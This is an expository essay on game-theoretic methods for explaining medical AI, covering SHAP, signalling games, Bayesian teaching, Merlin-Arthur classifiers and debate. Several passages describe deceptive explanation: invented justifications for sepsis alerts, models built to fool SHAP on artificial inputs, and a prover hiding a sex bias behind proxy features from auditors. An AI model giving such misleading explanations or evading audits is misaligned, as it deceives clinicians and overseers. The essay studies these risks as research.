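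Their example is a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The doctor asks why she has these symptoms, and the software answers that she has autoimmune haemolytic anaemia (destruction of red blood cells by the immune system) associated with a respiratory infection. This answer uses the diagnosis to explain the symptoms. The doctor then asks, "What about acute leukemia?" The software replies that leukaemia would not explain why the patient's blood contains no blasts (immature blood cells), or why it does contain panagglutinin, an antibody that reacts with almost any red cells. This reply uses the blood findings as evidence for the diagnosis, giving the doctor a reason to accept what she had doubted.

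Bodlović and colleagues take understanding to include the ability to reach correct conclusions about similar cases. A doctor who understood the diagnosis could say whether it would change if the patient had once been addicted to drugs. But she wasn't, so the answer wouldn't help the doctor treat her. They accept that some hypothetical questions help, such as which symptoms leukaemia would have caused, but only because the answers help to choose between diagnoses. They add that a person can gain understanding from a false theory, as physicists do from Newton's account of gravity, whereas a doctor needs the diagnosis to be true. They conclude that justification and understanding matter only so far as they lead to an accurate diagnosis.

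They complicate their own argument with an example in which the software happens to be right about this woman but would be wrong about any patient with other symptoms. They suggest that the doctor may not need to care, because her patient gets the correct diagnosis. But when she has to decide, she doesn't know that it is correct. If she learned that the software failed on every similar patient, she would have a strong reason to doubt it on this one. Questions about other patients are therefore more useful to her than their argument implies.

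The claim about what doctors want is philosophical and rests on a constructed dialogue, but it fits the interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues, in which clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to others. It also points to a risk that a doctor could get a sound justification that is unfaithful to the model's computation. The argument against leukaemia, for example, is good even if the software never used the blood results. PXP wouldn't catch this, because AGREE compares the software's explanation with the doctor's own reasons, so a ratification shows only that she finds the explanation plausible.

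### Permitted moves without payoffs

The rules of PXP and of Shaheen and colleagues' game determine which moves each party may make, but they don't assign payoffs, which are numbers for how much each party gains or loses from an outcome. Without payoffs, we can check whether a reply was allowed but can't work out whether a party would do better by misleading the other.

Suppose a company earns more when doctors follow its sepsis alerts. Its software could truthfully report that age over 70 added half a point, or invent a fever the model never used. If the doctor finds the invented reason more convincing, she ratifies it, and the session counts as intelligible for her. Whether the company gains from the lie depends on how much it earns from each extra alert doctors follow, how often they discover an invented reason, and how much it loses when they do. PXP includes none of these quantities.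 Shaheen and colleagues leave both malicious participants and the choice between permitted moves to future work. Models of signalling, and of debate between two AI systems before a human judge, include payoffs so researchers can ask when honesty is a party's best strategy.

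## Shapley values, signalling and teaching as games of explanation

In game theory, a game has players, the moves open to each, what each knows when choosing a move, and a payoff to each that depends on everyone's moves. A company that earns more when doctors follow its sepsis alerts is in a game with those doctors, and only the company knows what the model computed. Suppose it earns €10 whenever a doctor follows an alert. Doctors follow 60% of alerts with a truthful explanation and 80% of those with an invented one, and each invented explanation a doctor detects costs the company €500. Before detection costs, inventing explanations earns the company an extra €2 per alert on average, so it is profitable if doctors detect fewer than 1 in 250 of them.

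The doctor wants to treat the patients who have sepsis and no others. If she realises that the explainer can gain by lying, she will give the explanations less weight, and the 80% will fall. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium depends on who counts as a player in a theory of explanation and what the theory assumes they want.

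### Dividing the risk among the findings

In SHAP, the most common use of game theory in medical explanation, the players are the patient's findings, and the doctor is not one of them. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

This type of game has no moves. It has a value function v, where v(S) is what the players in a group S would earn without the others. For a medical model, v(S) is the prediction based on the findings in S, with comparison values filled in for the rest. The Shapley value of finding i is

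φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i, where |S| is the size of S and n is the number of players. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds by joining S. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds over all joining orders.

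Take the 74-year-old woman with all four findings, and hold fast breathing and age as present so that only lactate and blood pressure are players. Her risk would be 7.6% with neither sign, 18.2% with high lactate alone, 26.9% with low pressure alone and 50% with both. In percentage points, calculated from the unrounded risks:

| Order of joining | Lactate adds | Low pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10.7 | 31.8 |
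| Low pressure first | 23.1 | 19.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16.9 | 25.5 |

Each sign raises the risk more when it is added second, because the same increase in log-odds has a larger effect on a risk closer to 50%. The two Shapley values add up to 42.4 percentage points, the difference between 7.6% and 50%.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the full amount to be divided.
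- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) questions the additivity axiom, which a game theory textbook calls "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, we could split the 42.4 points equally, giving lactate and pressure 21.2 each, and still satisfy the other three axioms. People dividing money might have reasons to accept or reject such a split, but lactate and pressure are measurements, so the axioms have to be justified by producing numbers a doctor can use.

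Exact values also take a lot of computation. They require calculating four risks for two findings and more than a million for 20. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample.

### Which patients to compare with

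The 16.9 and 25.5 points account for the difference between the woman's 50% risk and the 7.6% baseline. In a ward where every patient has low blood pressure, her doctor may want to know why her risk is 50% rather than 26.9%. With 26.9% as the baseline, lactate gets all 23.1 points and blood pressure gets none.

SHAP usually compares a patient with the average prediction, but Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no actual case with that prediction. Suppose all the comparison patients breathe fast and are over 70, and half have both high lactate and low blood pressure while the other half have neither. Their average risk is 28.8%, but each patient's risk is either 7.6% or 50%.

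In this group the two signs always occur together, and the software has to decide what to assume about pressure when it uses only lactate. An interventional method fills in the missing pressure from the whole group, ignoring the lactate. A conditional method fills it in only from patients whose lactate is also high. The woman's values are then:

| Method | Lactate | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 8.4 | 12.8 |
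| Conditional | 10.6 | 10.6 |

With the conditional method, either sign reveals the other, so they share the credit equally even though the formula gives pressure more weight. The interventional method preserves the difference in weight by running the model on hypothetical patients with high lactate and normal pressure, a combination that no patient in the group has.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. An interventional explanation depends partly on predictions for patients who could not exist. They cite researchers who, to exploit this, built models that discriminated on realistic records but behaved differently on artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair.

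A conditional explanation can change when developers add a redundant input. Suppose the sepsis model now receives blood pressure from both a cuff and an arterial line, which always agree, and its predictions stay the same. If high lactate and low pressure are rare and unrelated in the comparison group, a conditional method gives lactate 19.0 points and each pressure reading 11.7. Lactate now tops the chart, although the woman's risk is still 50%.

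Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a variable that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it can expose a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers left out.

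In a reply to Kumar and colleagues, they argue that neither method is wrong and that the choice depends on the question. In a test on loan applications, they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. They also used gene data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking.

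By this argument, a doctor who asks why an alert went off needs interventional values, because she is asking about the model. A researcher looking for biological signs of sepsis may prefer conditional ones. But neither can tell from the name SHAP which kind they are getting. Chen and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally and then used the interventional calculation as an approximation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that experts still disagree about the choice, citing one group that recommends interventional values for almost every purpose and another that rejects them for risk management.

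### A decisive input with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, object to the value function itself. One of their examples is a model with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the case in the top row, A = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever B is. Yet if all four rows are equally common, A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 0.25. A's value is 0 because its contributions in the two possible orders cancel out. If A joins first, it raises the average output from 0.75 to 1. If B joins first, it raises the average to 1.25, and A then lowers it to 1.

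This cancelling can occur only when inputs interact. In a plain sum, such as the sepsis model's total in log-odds, a finding adds the same amount whatever the other findings are. Inputs interact in many neural networks, and Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem can also occur in models whose output changes smoothly.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, setting v(S) to 1 if the findings in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, A then scores 1 and B scores 0. For the woman's sepsis alert, lactate and pressure would score 0.5 each, because the risk reaches 30% only with both signs together. The doctor would learn from these scores what the alert required, but no longer that pressure raised the risk more than lactate did.

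Létoffé and colleagues compared the two scores on 11 datasets, measuring how much the top-ranked features overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation". The average overlap was close to zero on some datasets but 0.84 on another. The tests didn't involve users, so they can't show which score leads to better decisions. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that found no sign that ordinary SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

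### When the user might be an attacker

In a signalling game, one player has private information, called a type, and the other must act on that player's messages without knowing the type. *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022) uses such a game to describe the exchange between a model and a user who repeatedly sends it cases and receives a prediction and an explanation each time. The user is either honest or malicious. A malicious user wants to extract private information from the model or otherwise compromise it, and imitates an honest user until the explanations have revealed enough.

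The other player is the system, meaning the model, its explanation method and whatever rule controls access to them. It tracks π, the probability that the user is honest. When π is low, the system adds more random noise to its explanations, and it can block the user at any time. The payoffs depend on E, a single number for how informative the current explanation is:

| Event | User's payoff | System's payoff |
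|---|---|---|
| Honest user receives an explanation | P × E | r × E |
| Malicious user imitates an honest one | P × E | r × E |
| Malicious user attacks successfully | (M + d′) × E − d | −d′ |
| System blocks a malicious user | −k | k × E |

Here d is the cost of attacking, d′ is the damage, and M reflects what the attacker gains from the explanation. Kumari and colleagues assume that k is greater than r, so the system gains more by blocking an attacker than by serving a user. They let E drift and fluctuate at random, as share prices do in many economic models.

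The paper looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state, here E and π, and is the best response to the other's strategy in every state. The equilibrium is defined by two thresholds, U(π) and L(π). The system blocks the user once E reaches U(π). A malicious user keeps imitating while E is below L(π) and may attack at any moment once E is above it. The paper derives conditions under which exactly one such equilibrium exists.

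The tests were simulations based on 500 pictures of flowers, with no real users or patients. The system blocked the attacker with three explanation methods and failed with a fourth. The researchers had set the cost of attacking at 4.62 for the fourth method and between 13 and 35 for the others, so the result doesn't show that the method itself is less safe.

Explanations of a medical model can also leak patient data. *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) applies the same kind of game to attempts to find out whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. If the model was trained on patients from an HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was used could disclose their diagnosis. A hospital that lets outsiders question its model therefore has to consider what a long series of explanations reveals, as well as each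 explanation individually.

Because the system can't reliably identify who is asking, it adds some noise to honest doctors' explanations too, which makes those explanations less faithful. A doctor who asks many questions about an unusual patient may also look suspicious. If the system blocked her, she would lose access to the explanation while treating the patient. The game leaves out this harm, because an honest user's payoff is the same before and after a block. Staff logins might be a better safeguard, since they reduce uncertainty about who the user is.

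### Choosing examples that teach

Bayesian teaching assumes that the user wants to understand the model and that the system is trying to help. It explains a prediction by showing past cases, and it chooses those most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion about the model:

P_T(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) × P_T(D) / Σ over D′ of [ P_L(Θ | D′) × P_T(D′) ]

Θ is the conclusion to teach and D is a set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who sees D will reach that conclusion. P_T(D) is the teacher's prior preference for D, which might favour smaller sets. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible set D′, so that the teacher's choice probabilities sum to 1. If three equally preferred sets would convince the learner with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the teacher picks them with probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07.

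Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used this method to explain a network that looked for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on X-rays. The examples were meant to teach radiologists the network's answer for an image, even when that answer was wrong. Each set had four X-rays: one that the network had correctly labelled "pneumothorax", one that it had incorrectly labelled "pneumothorax", and one of each for "no pneumothorax". The software sampled 10,000 sets and chose one that would almost certainly lead a simulated learner to the network's answer. This learner was a small program fitted to the four examples, so the method assumes that radiologists learn from examples in roughly the same way.

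The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student. In the first of three blocks, they diagnosed eight X-rays themselves, looked at the four examples for each one and predicted the network's answer. On average, they predicted six of the eight answers correctly (range five to seven). The network was wrong on half of the X-rays by design, and the predictions tracked its answers even after Folke and colleagues accounted for the participants' own diagnoses.

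It isn't clear that the examples produced this result. Before predicting, participants also saw a heat map of the X-ray, which showed the network's probability of pneumothorax at each point. The network derived its answer from these probabilities, so a participant could often have read the answer off the map. Every block included some explanation.

In the other two blocks, participants saw the network's answer and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. One block had both examples and heat maps, and the other had only a heat map of the X-ray in question. Across both blocks, participants certified the network in 46 of 64 cases when it was right and 25 of 64 when it was wrong. Folke and colleagues describe this as appropriate trust. But adding the examples, which were the part Bayesian teaching had selected, made no reliable difference.

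Participants mostly certified the network when they agreed with it. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong answer, they gave agreement as a reason, which suggests they had made the same mistake. An earlier study with non-experts and everyday images found that examples helped people recognise correct answers and heat maps helped them spot errors. With eight participants, the X-ray study could easily have missed a modest benefit from examples, but it provides no evidence of one.

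### What happens if the teacher is dishonest

Bayesian teaching doesn't require Θ to be true. If the sepsis company set Θ to "this model rarely misses sepsis", the formula would select the past patients most likely to convince a doctor of that, even if the model often misses it. Folke and colleagues' rule that every set must include two of the network's mistakes would make this harder, but the rule is part of P_T(D), which the company would also control.

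SHAP's game doesn't include the user, so it can't represent a conflict between the company and the doctor. The company still chooses the baseline, the method and the list of inputs. It could remove low blood pressure from the woman's explanation by comparing her with patients who all have it. Every number would still be correct, so the doctor would find no false statement in the explanation.

Kumari and colleagues allow for conflict, but only the user can be malicious. To model a company that misleads doctors, we have to give the private information to the side that explains, the sender. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) describes what can happen in such games. If both sides have the same goal, the sender reveals everything. If their goals differ and they choose their strategies simultaneously, the sender may report only coarse categories,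 such as "high risk" rather than 50%. If the sender commits to a strategy first, it may do best by choosing some of its messages at random. Merlin-Arthur classifiers, a type of proof game, instead test the deciding party against one that deliberately selects misleading evidence.

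## Proof games that test whether an explanation is informative

In a proof game, a prover selects evidence and a verifier decides from that evidence alone. Computer scientists first used such games to study how a verifier can check a claim from a prover it has no reason to trust. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turned one of these games into a classifier made of three programs.

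The program Merlin sees the whole image and selects a small part of it, called a feature, that should lead Arthur to the correct class. Morgana also sees the whole image but selects a feature that should lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur sees only the feature, without knowing whether it came from Merlin or Morgana, and answers with a class or "don't know". Merlin's feature serves as the explanation. Arthur cannot have used any other part of the image, but the feature may still carry no information about the diagnosis.

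### A code in the corners

Suppose a hospital has chest X-rays of 50 ill and 50 healthy people, and both top corners are plain black in all 100. Without Morgana, training rewards Merlin and Arthur only for correct answers, so they could settle on a code in which Merlin sends the top-left corner if the patient is ill and the top-right if healthy. Arthur would classify all 100 patients correctly, but a doctor who asked for the reason would see a black square.

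Measuring a feature's precision can detect this problem. For a feature taken from an ill patient, precision is the share of ill people among all those whose X-ray contains it. Every X-ray has the same top-left corner, so that corner's precision is 50%, no better than chance. Arthur learns the diagnosis only from which corner Merlin chooses, because the corner looks the same in ill and healthy people.

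Morgana can exploit the code by sending Arthur the top-left corner of a healthy patient's X-ray, which makes him answer "ill". This works for all 50 healthy patients, and sending the top-right corner works for all 50 ill ones. Once Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both corners, Merlin has to send something else.

Suppose one spot in the lung shows a shadow in 40 of the 50 ill patients and 10 of the 50 healthy ones, and is clear in everyone else. Of the 50 patients with a shadow, 40 are ill, so the shadow's precision for illness is 80%. If Merlin always sends this spot, and Arthur answers "ill" to a shadow and "healthy" to a clear spot, Arthur classifies 80 of the 100 patients correctly. Morgana can mislead Arthur only about the other 20, because it can only send what is in the image.

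Completeness and soundness measure how well Arthur does. Completeness is the share of patients whom Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share of patients for whom Morgana fails to make Arthur give a wrong diagnosis, so an answer of "don't know" counts as a success.

| Arthur's strategy | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the corner code | 100% | 0% |
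| Always answer "don't know" | 0% | 100% |
| Judge by the spot in the lung | 80% | 80% |

Either rate alone can be perfect when Arthur is useless, so both have to be high.

### Training against both provers

Arthur is a neural network that returns a probability for each class and for "don't know". Wäldchen and colleagues train it to minimise

L = (1 − γ) × L_Merlin + γ × L_Morgana

L_Merlin = −log P(correct class | Merlin's feature)

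L_Morgana = −log [ P(correct class | Morgana's feature) + P("don't know" | Morgana's feature) ]

The developers choose γ, which sets how much soundness counts relative to completeness. Merlin selects features that make L_Merlin small, and Morgana selects features that make L_Morgana large. Each may select only a limited number of pixels, and the software fills in the rest of the image with a fixed or random value.

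Take an ill patient, set γ to 0.75, and let Arthur give its preferred answer a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each:

| What happens | L_Merlin | L_Morgana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both provers send corners, and Arthur trusts the code | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Both provers send corners, and Arthur answers "don't know" | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Merlin sends a real sign of illness, which Arthur accepts, and Morgana sends a corner, which Arthur doesn't | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

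With γ at 0, only the L_Merlin column would count, and the code would do as well as the real sign.

### What the theorem guarantees

Developers can measure completeness and soundness on test images, but they usually can't measure precision. A piece of an X-ray large enough to indicate a disease will hardly ever recur exactly in another patient, so developers can't count how often patients with that piece have the disease. The main theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues gives a minimum precision based on completeness and soundness.

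Write Pr(M) for the average precision of the features Merlin selects, taken over all patients. Let ε_c be the share of patients whom Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's feature, and ε_s the share whom Arthur misclassifies because of Morgana's, each for whichever class has the higher rate. Then

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − κα⁻¹ε_s / (1 − ε_c + κα⁻¹B⁻¹ε_s)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate, α, measures Morgana's success at finding misleading features relative to Merlin's success at finding helpful ones. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, describes an unusual property of some datasets.

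In the lung example, both error rates are 0.2 and the other three quantities are 1, if the lung spot is the only feature Merlin may send. The theorem then guarantees an average precision of at least 60%. The true figure is 68%, because the precision is 80% for the 80 patients whom Arthur gets right and 20% for the rest. (An ill patient with a clear spot shares it with 40 healthy people and only 10 ill ones.)

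The guarantee depends heavily on κ and α. If the classes are the same size and both error rates are only 1%, it is:

| κ divided by α | Guaranteed average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 49% |

The paper also expresses the result as mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is one bit. An average precision of 98% guarantees that features reduce this by at least 0.86 bits on average, 80% guarantees at least 0.28 bits, and 50% gives no guarantee of any reduction.

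A second theorem does not use κ or α, but it assumes that Arthur and Morgana play perfectly. If Arthur then fails on a share ε_M of patients, we can remove at most that share so that, among the rest, each of Merlin's features occurs in only one class. Otherwise, Morgana could use a feature that occurs in both classes to mislead Arthur about one of the remaining patients, but we have already removed everyone on whom Arthur fails.

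In the lung example, this means leaving out the 20 patients with a misleading spot. Every remaining shadow then belongs to an ill patient, but this does not help the 20 who were left out. A perfect Morgana also has to try every possible feature. This is feasible for a record with 14 entries, which has at most 3,432 combinations of seven, but not for an X-ray.

### One fruit or many fish

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with 14 invented pictures. Class A has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six different fish. Class B has six pictures that each show one of those fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Each fruit or fish appears in one picture per class, so its precision is 50%.

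Even so, Merlin can send a fruit for class A and a fish for class B, and Arthur will classify 12 of the 14 pictures correctly. Morgana can mislead Arthur only about the two crowded pictures. Completeness and soundness are both 86%, although no feature is informative about the class.

This works because the fruits are spread out in class A and crowded together in class B. A given fruit appears in one in six of class A's fruit pictures but in all of class B's, since class B has only one. The ratio between these shares is 6. κ is the highest average of such ratios that any set of features gives, which here is also 6. Assuming that κ is 1 would give a lower bound of 71% on the average precision. With the correct κ, the bound is only 36%, which is consistent with the true value of 50%. With 99 fruits and 99 fish, completeness and soundness would both reach 99%, but the precision would still be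 50%.

The medical equivalent would be 99 different small marks, each present in one ill patient, and a single healthy patient who has them all. Nobody can calculate κ for a large set of real images to rule out such a case, unlikely as it seems. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of features in one image. If features are cut-outs of a fixed size, this limit is roughly the number of pixels. If Merlin can send any set of pixels, it grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Neither limit is low enough to give a useful guarantee for an X-ray.

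Even if a dataset contains such a set of features, Merlin and Arthur still have to find it. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves that finding the least informative features that still pass given tests of completeness and soundness is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so could also be used to find the most closely connected group of a given size in any network, a problem already known to be hard. If a further conjecture holds, no fast method can reliably find even a close approximation.

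These results concern the hardest datasets, and a particular collection of X-rays could be much easier to exploit. Wäldchen also warns that the results don't yet rule out deceptive selection.

### When Morgana is too weak

The other quantity, α, compares the two provers on images that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully. α is 1 if Morgana can exploit such features in the wrong class as often as Merlin can use them in the right one. Morgana only has to find the misleading features that Merlin would find.

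Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case where this fails. Each image in class A has a few bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Each also has a counterpart in class B with the same bright pixels and many more. Merlin sends all the bright pixels from a class A image, but for a class B image he sends one more bright pixel than he would for class A. Arthur always identifies the class correctly by counting the pixels and checking their total.

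But the pixels Merlin sends for class A also appear in the class B counterpart, so they don't indicate the class. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find the few pixels in a crowded class B image that add up to the right total, another problem with no known fast solution. Merlin can find them easily because a class A image contains no other bright pixels. Arthur would therefore pass a soundness test even though the features are uninformative.

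A weak Morgana matters most when an auditor is testing someone else's product. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as hiring software, and that an auditor could check soundness with their own Morgana. Suppose an auditor tests the lung classifier, but their Morgana finds the misleading spot in only 2 of the 20 patients who have one. Soundness then appears to be 98%. If the auditor assumes that α is 1, the formula implies that average precision is at least 78%, but it is actually 68%.

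### Handwritten digits and census records

Programs do develop codes like the one in the corners. When Wäldchen and colleagues trained Merlin and Arthur without Morgana to recognise five handwritten digits, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when the features had become uninformative. With Morgana, the error rate rose when Merlin could send only a few pixels, as it should when there is little evidence.

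The researchers tested the theorem on pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. These images are so simple that small pieces recur, so they could estimate precision directly. One piece of a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. Assuming κ was not large and α was not tiny, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision. The two were close for large features, but the guarantee fell sharply for very small features, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits.

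The other experiment tested whether Merlin could hide a bias. The researchers trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one entry per person, and penalised it for sending the entry for sex. Without Morgana, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur could still tell them apart. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped Merlin from sending sex, but it also ended the discrimination, as accuracy fell to 45%.

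Ordinary post-hoc methods did not provide this protection. For each of six such methods, the researchers trained a network that identified sex with about 98% accuracy while the method gave little weight to the entry for sex.

However, the game has a loophole. When the records also included family relationship, Merlin avoided sending the entry for sex, and Arthur was still right 71% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because relationship does indicate sex. But an auditor who sees the relationship entry still has to recognise it as a substitute for sex.

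### Playing with concepts instead of pixels

Scattered pixels are hard for people to interpret, and searching through them takes a lot of computation. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses concepts in the game instead, as in a concept bottleneck model. For photographs, an existing program scores each image for 10,000 words and short phrases from web captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies the photograph from the selected scores alone. For computer-generated scenes, Merlin and Morgana each select 12 of 64 entries that describe the objects.

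| Images | Pixel game, completeness | Concept game, completeness | Concept game, soundness | Ordinary network, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-1k (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.94% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic (photographs, classes defined by logical rules) | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (generated scenes) | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100% | 97.9% |
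| CLEVR-Hans7 (generated scenes) | 97.6% | 97.9% | 100% | 98.7% |

The concept game clearly works better than the pixel game on photographs. Its high soundness is less impressive, because the pixel game's soundness was also high on CIFAR-100 (96.3%), even though it classified only 15.3% of the photographs correctly.

The two wins over an ordinary network on photographs probably come from the concept scores rather than from the game. Before Turan and colleagues added the provers, Arthur alone correctly classified 86.0% of CIFAR-100, 77.1% of ImageNet-1k and 81.4% of COCOLogic. Restricting Arthur to 32 selected scores and training it against Morgana therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 to 10 percentage points. Morgana was still necessary, because with γ at 0, completeness stayed high but soundness was only 37.9% on CIFAR-100, 10.4% on ImageNet-1k and 51.8% on COCOLogic.

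Turan and colleagues did not calculate the guaranteed precision. They could not estimate κ or α, and two photographs will almost never have exactly the same 32 scores. They use the theorem to motivate the design and don't claim that it certifies their results.

High soundness also doesn't mean that people will understand the concepts. For photographs of candles, the five concepts that Merlin selected most often were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". Arthur also receives a precise score for each word, so the same leakage can occur as in concept bottleneck models.

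### From Arthur to a doctor

None of these three papers reports a medical application or a study in which people read the selected features. The guarantee applies to a trained Arthur and a particular dataset, and it might not hold for a doctor for several reasons.

A feature can be informative in the dataset but not in the clinic. The coloured patches in the skin photographs, for example, have a precision of 100% for "benign", so Merlin could send one as evidence and Morgana could never use one to mislead Arthur about a melanoma. Wäldchen and colleagues account for this with a further result, roughly that Merlin's features are either informative or misrepresented in the dataset. A dermatologist who saw the patch could tell which, but she could not tell from the completeness and soundness figures alone.

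Morgana can expose a shortcut only if some of the images contradict it, and Turan and colleagues saw this limit in practice. They trained models on generated scenes in which irrelevant details, such as a grey cube, were linked to a particular class, and tested them on scenes without that link. When every training scene had the link, the concept game classified 94.2% of the three-class test scenes correctly, compared with 95.0% for a similar network trained without the game. When 1% of the training scenes lacked the link, the game classified 97.1% correctly and the other network 94.8%.

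Doctors also know things that are not in the image. Suppose a patient's lung shadow is a scar from tuberculosis 20 years ago. The shadow's precision is 80% among all patients, but among people with old scars it may not help predict whether they are ill now. A highly precise feature can also be useless to a doctor who has already seen it.

Soundness, too, describes Arthur's answers rather than the doctor's. On ImageNet-1k, Arthur trained for 100 passes through about 1.2 million photographs while Morgana searched for its weaknesses. A radiologist can't train like that, so might be misled by a feature that Arthur has learned to ignore. Answering "don't know" doesn't count against Arthur in the soundness figure, whereas a doctor still has to decide what to do for the patient.

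Researchers could measure a radiologist's completeness and soundness directly by showing her features from both provers in random order. This would take a lot of reading, because even 1,000 images from each class would leave a margin of almost five percentage points on each error rate at 95% confidence, by the statistical bound that Wäldchen and colleagues use for test images. Her error rates might also change as she tired, and the result might not apply to her colleagues.

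Finally, Merlin may be wrong about a new patient. In some of the experiments by Wäldchen and colleagues, Merlin searched for the pixels most likely to lead Arthur to the correct class, so it needed to know that class in advance. The version by Turan and colleagues selects concepts without being given the correct class, but it can select evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Morgana isn't used once the software is in use, so the doctor doesn't see the findings that Merlin left out. An opponent in a debate would have a reason to point them out.

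## Debate between models with a person as judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge with less knowledge than the models picks the winner. The debate is a zero-sum game because one model's win is the other's loss.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't check directly. Two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which model said the most true and useful things. In this version, both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

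### Why honesty might win

Suppose a truthful debater beats a lying one 85% of the time, and two debaters with the same strategy each win half of their debates. A debater's chance of winning is then:

| | Opponent is truthful | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Truthful** | 50% | 85% |
| **Lying** | 15% | 50% |

Telling the truth gives the better chance whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be truthful. If judges were so easy to mislead that the liar won 55% of the time, the only equilibrium would be for both to lie. The case for debate therefore rests on the claim that truthful debaters beat liars, which needs several premises:

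- Training finds strong strategies. A model that hasn't learned to exploit its opponent's lies gives the opponent no reason to avoid them.
- Debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. They may choose which blood result to show, but they can't change its value.
- A false answer has a weak point, and the opponent is capable enough to find it.
- Defending that weak point is harder than exposing it.
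- The judge can recognise the weak point once the opponent has exposed it, and rules accordingly.

The central premise is the fourth, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. The intuition is that a liar has to keep every statement consistent with everything the opponent might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In one of their examples, a debater truthfully says that a hidden photograph shows a cat and points to its green eye. The liar says it shows a dog and that the green spot is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be more green above or below the spot, so the truthful debater can refute the lie by revealing a pixel there that isn't green.

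Debate can also shorten a check that would take a judge too long. Suppose one model reports that 412 of 1,024 patient records mention a seizure, and a second model disputes the count. The first model must then give a count for each half of the records. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the second model picks that half. After ten such steps only one record is left, and the judge reads it. Irving and colleagues use a similar argument about counting prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

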